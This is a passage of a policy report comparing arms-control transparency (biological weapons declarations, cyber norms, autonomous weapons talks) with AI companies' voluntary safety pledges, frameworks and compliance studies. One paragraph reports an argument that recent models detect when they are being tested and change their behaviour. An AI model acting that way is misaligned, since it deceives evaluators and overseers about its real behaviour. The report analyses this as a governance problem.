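A defector revealed far more about the programme than the returns did. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain and described the work to its intelligence service. Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev's government in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited several institutes, where their hosts continued to deny the allegations.

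In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had continued in violation of the treaty. In its return for that year, Russia admitted on Form F to offensive work until March 1992. British and American officials considered the account seriously incomplete. That September Russia agreed to let them visit suspect sites, but the two sides never settled the terms for visits to military laboratories, and the arrangement lapsed within a few years.

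No one checked the declarations, so the chance of catching a false one (*q* in the earlier testing example) was close to zero unless spies or defectors came forward. Honest and dishonest governments could file equally easily, so a declaration revealed little about the government that sent it. Likewise, a claim in an AI company's safety document reveals little about the company if outsiders cannot examine the evidence.

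The false returns probably did not fool the US government, since Reagan had accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty in a report to Congress three years before the first return. Governments without large intelligence services had less reason to doubt them. Shearer's interviewees thought that analysts should compare a return with other sources. For the Soviet programme, these were satellite photographs, the deaths in Sverdlovsk and Pasechnik's testimony.

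### The protocol that the United States rejected

The Soviet admission, together with evidence of a secret programme in Iraq, strengthened the case for adding verification to the treaty. A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group, which began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995. The Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth was its coordinator for confidence-building measures (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1996) and later chaired the whole group.

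The protocol would have made the declarations legally binding. In an early draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group, each party "shall declare annually" whether it has a biological defence programme. The drafters had put much of the text in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and had not agreed whether a government should give a "detailed" or a "brief" description of its programme.

By spring 2001 Tóth had written a compromise text that combined compulsory declarations with visits to declared sites, investigations of suspected violations and a permanent organisation to carry them out. It would have sharply increased both obligation and delegation on the scales of Abbott and colleagues.

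On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text and that no amendment would make it acceptable. One reason was that the text offered little assurance of detecting a violation. A weapons programme can use the same equipment as a vaccine plant and fit into a small building. Inspectors would mostly have visited sites that governments had declared, so a government could have hidden a programme at an undeclared site.

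Supporters, including most of America's European allies, replied that the protocol could be useful without catching every violation. A false declaration would become a breach of law, and other governments would have grounds to demand an investigation if a suspicious laboratory was missing from a declaration. This argument is more persuasive for a programme like the Soviet one, with dozens of sites and thousands of staff who might talk, than for a small team in a single laboratory.

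The other main American objection was that visits would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry and a large biological defence programme, and knowing the programme's weak points would have helped an enemy. Supporters pointed out that the text let the host control what visitors saw, and that chemical companies already accepted inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention.

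The two objections were hard to satisfy together, because each restriction that protects a secret also makes detection less likely. Critics added that American negotiators had themselves pressed for some of the restrictions that weakened the text. In September 2001 journalists revealed secret American projects, one of which had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The US government said the projects were defensive and therefore lawful, but it had not listed them in its annual declarations.

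The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so one state's refusal was enough to stop it. At the review conference that winter, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. The delegates suspended the conference for a year and never agreed on a final declaration.

The attempt to write a binding agreement may also have held back the existing measures. The 1996 review conference left the forms unchanged, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit says this was possibly because the Ad Hoc Group was already working on the subject. After the talks collapsed, the parties kept using the 1991 forms for another decade. Returns fell from 52 in 1996 to 41 in 2001, although nobody has shown that the negotiations caused the decline.

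### The working group since 2022

The parties did not seriously return to verification until December 2022, when the ninth review conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group's mandate, reproduced in its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), covers seven topics, including confidence-building measures and verification. The group must report to the next review conference, in 2027.

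Russia, whose predecessor filed the false returns, told the Working Group in August 2025 that it fully supports legally binding verification. Iran also called for a binding instrument. But Russia and Iran are the two delegations that have raised objections in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States has raised questions about the words "legally-binding".

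The parties are also divided over whether the existing declarations could become part of a binding system. Switzerland suggested in 2025 that some of them might become legally binding if the parties create a verification regime. Other delegations thought the forms were unsuitable as a model because they were never meant for assessing compliance. Russia wants a new form on military biological work that countries do abroad. Several of Shearer's interviewees saw the proposal as politically motivated, and one feared that the answers would be used for disinformation.

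The group missed its first deadline, in December 2025. Three days after its session that month closed, Russia's procedural objections ended the treaty's annual meeting on its opening day, as CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) describes. By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, including the whole section on confidence-building measures. This agreement is provisional, because no party has to stand by any paragraph unless the group adopts the entire report by consensus.

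Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The working group's final scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told delegates in a video message that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance. The draft report would not create one, but it proposes another working group to discuss verification. In August, delegates were still arguing over whether any arrangements the new group discussed could be legally binding.

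## UN talks on cyber operations and autonomous weapons

Governments have written voluntary rules for cyber operations by states and for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. No treaty deals specifically with either, whereas governments had outlawed biological weapons before they began to declare their laboratories. In November 2026 governments agreed to start work on an international instrument for autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be legally binding.

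Cyber operations and autonomous weapons resemble AI more than troop movements or reactors do. Civilian and military uses overlap, private firms hold much of the capability, and conduct is hard to observe. For example, a drone that waits for an operator's approval before it strikes can look identical to one that does not, because the difference is in the software.

### Voluntary norms for cyberspace

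In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state conduct online. Under three of them, a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure (such as its power grid), attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies, or knowingly let others use its territory for unlawful cyber operations. Most of the rest call for cooperation or protection, such as helping a state under attack. Under the one norm on disclosure, states should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly and should share the remedies.

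The norm on critical infrastructure is weaker than it sounds. It covers only operations that violate a state's obligations under international law. Governments disagree about what that law forbids, and no court or agency is responsible for deciding.

The OSCE, whose members also carry out the Vienna Document, adopted 11 voluntary confidence-building measures for cyberspace in 2013 and five more in 2016. Under these measures, members may share their cyber strategies and their views of current threats, name officials for others to contact, and hold consultations when an incident could cause political tension. In May 2024 the UN opened a global directory, also voluntary, in which each government can list a diplomat and a technical expert to call in an emergency. More than 100 governments have joined.

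| Text | What governments should disclose | To whom | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN cyber norms, 2015 | Software flaws and remedies | Those who can fix them | No official body |
| OSCE measures, 2013 and 2016 | Strategies, views on threats, contacts | Other OSCE members | Officials can test the contacts |
| UN directory, 2024 | Contacts | Other governments in the directory | The UN tests whether contacts respond |
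| Guiding principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | Nothing | – | – |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | "Appropriate information" on how they apply it | Not specified | No official body |

### How governments have used and broken the norms

On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on states to follow the 11 norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with that attack and with NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017. The White House estimated that NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide. Russia denied responsibility.

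It is less clear whether hackers break the norm when they enter a power company's network but damage nothing. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of US energy, water and transport companies to prepare to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it and has accused the United States of attacking Chinese infrastructure. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, writes that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the effort to devise norms.

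Governments have used the norms mainly to criticise each other. After a cyber attack disabled Albanian government services in 2022, the United States blamed Iran, accused it of disregarding the norm on critical infrastructure, and imposed sanctions. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran. The norms gave the accusers a shared standard to cite, although they could have taken the same steps without one.

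The United States also used a confidence-building channel in 2016, when it warned Russia about interference in the American presidential election. It sent the message over a link that the two governments had built for nuclear notices and extended to cyber incidents in 2013. Russia denied interfering. Little is publicly known about how governments have used the UN directory in real emergencies, and they would probably keep such calls secret.

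Private security companies do much of the checking that no official body does. They find malicious code on their customers' networks and often publish what they learn about its origin. Like the radiation monitors that detected the Chernobyl cloud, they give outsiders evidence that the responsible state does not control. However, they cannot report operations that no one detects, and governments often dispute their conclusions about who carried out an attack.

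Disclosing software flaws can also help attackers. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. Unlike the UN norm, these rules are legally binding, but Western analysts fear that Chinese intelligence agencies use the reports to break into foreign systems before anyone fixes the flaws. A law requiring AI companies to report dangerous capabilities to their own government could raise the same suspicion abroad.

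### Why no treaty on state conduct followed

Russia first raised information security at the UN in 1998 and has repeatedly called for a treaty. In 2023, it circulated a treaty outline with a few allies, including Belarus and North Korea. Russian diplomats argue that voluntary norms restrain nobody and that existing law has gaps. They also want a treaty to protect state sovereignty and require governments to prove their accusations. China joined Russia in proposing a code of conduct in 2011 and a revised version in 2015. It has pressed less hard for a full treaty but also wants to keep open the option of new binding rules.

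Western governments reply that existing international law already applies online, as a UN expert group agreed in 2013, and that states should first follow the norms they have accepted. They distrust the term "information security", which in Russian and Chinese usage covers what people publish as well as attacks on computers. A treaty that used it in this sense could give legal cover to censorship. Verification would also be difficult, because malicious code is easy to copy and hide, and states can use the same tools to test their own defences.

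Russia risks little by calling for a treaty that others are sure to reject, so its support for one is weak evidence that it would comply. The Western position also has a problem, because governments cannot agree on how existing law applies. Expert talks collapsed in 2017, partly over self-defence and the laws of war. Meyer lists reports that UN expert groups adopted by consensus in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021, leaving a six-year gap after the 2015 norms.

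The UN General Assembly adopted a convention on cybercrime in December 2024. It obliges its parties to criminalise acts such as hacking and online fraud, and to help each other obtain electronic evidence. It is aimed at people whom the police can prosecute and does not regulate state conduct, such as the operations of armies and intelligence services. The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force.

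On state conduct, governments agreed only to a permanent forum for talks. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six rounds of expert groups since 2004 and two of working groups open to all states. The second working group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. A day earlier its chair, Gafoor (2025), was still appealing to delegations for "utmost flexibility". The report set up the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in July 2026. According to IISD, one of its groups covers specific security challenges and another helps countries build their cyber defences. The new body has not raised obligation or delegation on Abbott and colleagues' scales, because the norms remain voluntary and nobody rules on breaches.

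### Principles and declarations on military AI

Most talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In 2019 the parties adopted 11 guiding principles. One is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (quoted in Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). Others concern legal reviews of new weapons and the risk that terrorists acquire them. None of the principles commits a state to tell another what its weapons can do or how it tests them.

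The United States launched a broader text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, in The Hague in February 2023 and issued the final version that November. It covers all military uses of AI, not only weapons. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reported 47 endorsing states that month, and the number had reached 58 by late 2024. Most of the endorsing states were allies or partners of the United States, and neither China nor Russia had endorsed it.

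Under the declaration, states should put military AI through "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" throughout its life cycle. If a system keeps learning after deployment, they should check that its safety features still work. They should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The February version included a statement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The final text omits it, although the American and Chinese presidents made a similar statement in 2024.

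The provisions on transparency mostly concern a military's own staff. AI systems should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel", which gives foreign governments no access. Endorsing states also promise to publicise their commitment and "release appropriate information" on how they carry it out, but each state decides what is appropriate. A state could therefore comply fully without publishing any test results. In the worked example of two developers, an untrustworthy developer could endorse such a text as easily as a trustworthy one.

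Support for voluntary texts on military AI has recently weakened. More than 50 states endorsed the document from the first summit on responsible military AI, held in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the second summit's document, in Seoul in 2024. RSIS (2026) counted only 40 endorsements of the third soon after the February 2026 summit in Spain. The United States and China declined to join, and Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that strained transatlantic relations made some other countries hesitate. CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* refers to training and other support "previously done" under the Political Declaration, which suggests this work has slowed or stopped.

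### The Geneva decision of November 2026

In 2023 the CCW parties asked a group of government experts to write, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase allowed opponents of a treaty to take part. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) puts the number at more than 70 a year later.

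In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6 for a resolution that urged the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The United States, which had supported a similar resolution in 2024, voted against it, as did Russia and Israel. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration in Washington was probably one reason for the US shift.

The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. They agreed on how to characterise a lethal autonomous weapon, on the need for human judgement and control, and on measures to reduce risk. A few days later, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting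 Parties*. France listed subjects that still needed work, including the technical side of testing and evaluation and the legal review of modified weapons. Both matter for transparency because a software update made after the original tests can change how a weapon behaves.

At the same meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The United States asked for several more years of work on how existing law applies. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they follow the laws of war when they use autonomous weapons, and called this a confidence-building and transparency measure. The United States has thus argued that existing law is largely sufficient for both cyber operations and autonomous weapons. Russia argues the same about autonomous weapons but the opposite about cyber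 operations, so its support for binding rules seems to depend on whether they would suit it.

The parties met again in Geneva from 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on new rules, and Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal for a binding protocol by 2028 shrank:

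1. By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
2. During Friday night the protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
3. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
4. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

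Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia for the last two changes. In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" but did not name them.

On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. They did not settle whether it would be legally binding, although about 100 states wanted binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepts that people could view it less positively.

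### Whether the voluntary texts helped or delayed the decision

The 2019 principles supplied some of the content. India's delegate said in September 2026 that the experts' elements "build upon and concretize" them. The American delegate said that agreement on how to characterise these weapons had "long eluded us". Governments could hardly have started writing an instrument without some idea of which weapons it would cover, and they got one from the years of non-binding work.

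But the new mandate is a smaller step than it may appear. The parties had already told the experts in 2021 to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as GGE on LAWS (2022) records, and no treaty resulted. In 2026 the experts' task changed to producing an instrument by a set date.

The best evidence of delay is about the Geneva talks themselves, not the principles. States that want a treaty can write one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bruun and colleagues observe that the experts' three-year mandate made states cautious in other forums while they waited for the result. Without the Geneva talks, the majority might have started separate negotiations sooner. But such a treaty would probably have left out the United States and Russia, which are among the leading developers of these weapons.

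The voluntary texts are a less convincing explanation for American and Russian opposition. Russia said in September that its position was unchanged, and it would probably have blocked a binding mandate in 2019 as well. The Political Declaration seems to have made little difference, because the United States resisted binding rules before and after launching it, and Russia never endorsed it. Any of the 128 parties can still stop the new instrument from becoming a binding protocol, because that decision also requires consensus.

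## AI company pledges at the White House and Seoul

Company pledges do not need consensus because each company signs for itself, whereas one government's objection could hold up all the others at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. In July 2023, seven American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

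According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders
2. work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and insiders
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
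5. help users to recognise AI-made sound and images
6. publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and safety testing of significant new models
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The sixth commitment is the main one on transparency. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, but only to the extent that a company can responsibly publish the results, and it sets no deadline. None of the eight commitments requires a company to report an accident. The second comes closest, but in it companies promise only to "work toward" sharing information.

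The companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The July version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), already contained this clause. Fortune (2023) described the pledges as an immediate way to address risks before a longer push for laws in Congress. As with the 1985 guidelines on nuclear accidents, the drafters expected something binding to follow. But the clause does not specify whose regulations would count, or who would decide whether they covered the same issues. The laws that now cover parts of the pledges came from American states and the European Union.

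Some observers doubted from the start that the companies would keep their word. James Steyer, head of the non-profit Common Sense Media, said in a statement quoted by Fortune that history suggested many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges.

### Pledges in Seoul, the G7 and China

Britain and South Korea gathered a more international group of companies for a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The 16 signatories included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Zhipu from China, and most of the leading American developers. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) repeats most of the White House list and adds a promise that each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

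A framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company chose them. It also had to describe what the company would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The thresholds had to be clear enough for someone to assess whether a model had crossed them. A company that changed its approach had to publish the change and its reasons. Companies could withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details from the public, but were supposed to share them with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

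Four more companies joined later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies that have published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of those 12 companies by the non-profit SaferAI, names six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The promise to publish a framework was the easiest to monitor, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document. Six companies still broke it, and no one had the power to penalise them.

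Governments had more trouble getting access to the models themselves. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

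The G7 group of wealthy democracies instead asked companies to fill in a questionnaire. It covers the 11 actions in the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, including risk assessment and incident reporting. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the scheme and publishes the answers. The first round, which began in February 2025, produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school among the participants.

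OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* records that participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, fearing it would penalise honesty and discourage others from joining. The worry is reasonable, since in a voluntary scheme a company that admits a weakness may look worse than one that stays silent. But without comparison, a careful developer gains little from giving a detailed answer. Some participants used their reports as a diplomatic signal that they followed international norms, but under the theory set out earlier, a signal that anyone can send easily reveals little about the sender.

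In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version of the questionnaire. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations promised to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic and Google had both reported in 2025 but were not on the list, although organisations can submit reports at any time.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a separate pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to test models before release, disclose their safety measures, and explain clearly what their models can and cannot do. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found the wording so close to the Seoul text in places that the drafters had probably drawn on it. The main difference is that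 the Chinese commitments do not require companies to set thresholds beyond which they would stop. They also go further on data security and mention safeguards for open-source models.

The Chinese pledge also has closer ties to the state. A ministry guides the alliance. Singer writes that the alliance's recommendations and an industry pledge from 2019 and 2020 became a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company therefore has more reason than an American one to treat a voluntary pledge as a sign that a law is coming.

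There is little evidence yet of how well the signatories comply. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that helps run the alliance, presented an expanded text in July 2025. In its *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was missing from this second round, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had fulfilled the commitments they made there.

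| Pledge | What companies disclose | To whom | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Capabilities, limitations and safety tests of new models | The public, with some risks shared among companies and governments | No official body |
| Seoul, 2024 | A safety framework and how the company applies it | The public, with sensitive details for trusted bodies | No official body |
| Chinese commitments, 2024 | Safety measures, capabilities and limitations | The public and "all stakeholders" | CAICT has promised testing |
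| G7 scheme, 2025 | Answers to a questionnaire | The public, through the OECD | The OECD analyses the answers but does not inspect companies |

### Scoring the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of compliance. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge. For example, the commitment on model weights became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

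The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which signed last, scored lowest with 13 per cent. Among the commitments, the companies scored highest on marking AI-made sound and images, with an average of 92 per cent, but half of them had no audio or image models and got these points automatically. They averaged only 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

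Securing model weights had the lowest average score, 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. These figures count Palantir as a zero, but a table in the same paper gives it full marks, which would raise the average to 23 per cent and leave 10 companies on zero. Either way, most signatories had published nothing showing how they protected their weights.

The results on public reporting are the most relevant to mistrust between rivals. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since capabilities help sell a product. Only five published safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies were therefore most open about capabilities, although the theory of racing gives the weakest support for disclosing those and the strongest for disclosing testing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared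 non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

A company can score low without having broken a promise, because apart from the sixth commitment, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they had done. A company may also have good reasons not to describe its defences against thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that companies could say more without weakening their security, because at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights. Nor does a high score prove good conduct. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

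The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledge. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the September group averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the pledge may mostly have recorded what those companies already did or planned to do, much as the satellite treaty codified what governments were already reporting. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report of what they changed, within six months of signing.

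Two researchers first scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 decisions. They attribute much of the disagreement to the pledge's vague wording, which commits companies to "protecting children" and "advancing privacy" without specifying how much action would be enough.

### What the safety frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues found the same problem in the frameworks that companies published after Seoul. They scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. The table compares their scores with those of Wang and colleagues, who covered only eight of these companies.

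| Company | White House pledges, evidence to end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| G42 | – | 24% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| xAI | – | 16% |
| Magic | – | 11% |
| Naver | – | 10% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The median framework scored 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, with practices that other industries had decades to develop, so the gaps between companies are more informative than the low scores. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

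Their most important finding for transparency is that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has broken its word. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, so a company can keep its promise whether it pauses or not. xAI, for instance, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", without defining either word. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. The Seoul text said it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, which is difficult when a framework uses words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

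The frameworks were clearer about procedure. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50 per cent for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, although some assessors who now work inside AI companies have since gained a limited right to publish. Stelling and colleagues scored only what the documents promise, so a careful company could score worse than a careless one if its document was thinner.

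The December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers lead, gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The fall partly reflects a harder test, because the researchers had changed many of the questions. IBM came first with 95 points, although it had scored only 53 per cent in the study by Wang and colleagues. The index also covers topics such as training data and computing power, so a developer can score well by being open about how it built a model while publishing little about how it guards the weights.

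The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. This timing suggests that the prospect of regulation improved the frameworks more than the Seoul pledge did. But the index concludes that the frameworks "have weak teeth", because some still lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

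*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so a company could report its results honestly and still mislead its readers. Better documents would not solve this problem. Rost rates voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design among six ways of governing AI, but these are one analyst's judgements.

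### Late and missing system cards

Three disputes arose in 2025 over the promise to report on new models. In March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, but it published a short model card only about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the British government's institute, had examined the model.

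The White House text supports the critics because it covers "all new significant model public releases" within its scope and makes no exception for experiments, but it sets no deadline for publishing reports, which favours Google. Researchers can still use a report published after the release, but nobody can use it to object before the public has the model.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model didn't need one because it was not at the frontier. This was probably consistent with its pledge. Wang and colleagues note that the July 2023 version, which OpenAI signed, applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Under either wording, a company can release a cheaper or faster model without a report, even if far more people use it than use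 the company's most advanced one.

The case against xAI is stronger. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised in its draft framework to share evaluation results. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish a model card until late August. It had not signed the White House pledges, but in Seoul it had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations.

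In all three disputes, outsiders noticed the missing document at once. A false or incomplete one would have been much harder for them to detect, because the companies kept the test records.

### Frameworks that companies weakened

In August 2025 xAI also published the final version of its framework, without the specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 had by then exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. By removing the thresholds, xAI avoided having to explain what it would do about a model that was already on sale.

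OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. It said it would address that danger through its usage rules, for example by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns. The revision also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

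Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it released the third version of its framework. In earlier versions, it had committed to pausing training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. The new version dropped this promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, the world might be no safer. It still promised to delay development if it was ahead of other developers and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

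These explanations do not prove bad faith. In the earlier example of two developers, even a trustworthy one rushes if it thinks the other is unlikely to test. OpenAI and Anthropic both said their restraint depended partly on others. But Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure risk against their competitors, they could all lower their standards together.

The Seoul text lets companies revise their frameworks as long as they publish their reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic published reasons for their main changes, but Stelling and colleagues found other revisions across the industry that lacked a clear justification. Anthropic's change is harder to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model at all if its risks cannot be kept below the company's thresholds. The Future of Life Institute has called on Anthropic to reverse part of the 2026 revision, but the Seoul commitments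 give nobody the authority to require it.

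## AI company pledges written into law

Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework. The power comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027, and the European Union's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm. All four turn parts of the White House and Seoul pledges into legal duties.

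The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The table compares the pledges with the bill.

| Duty | Voluntary wording | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul: publish one by February 2025, with thresholds for intolerable risk | "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one |
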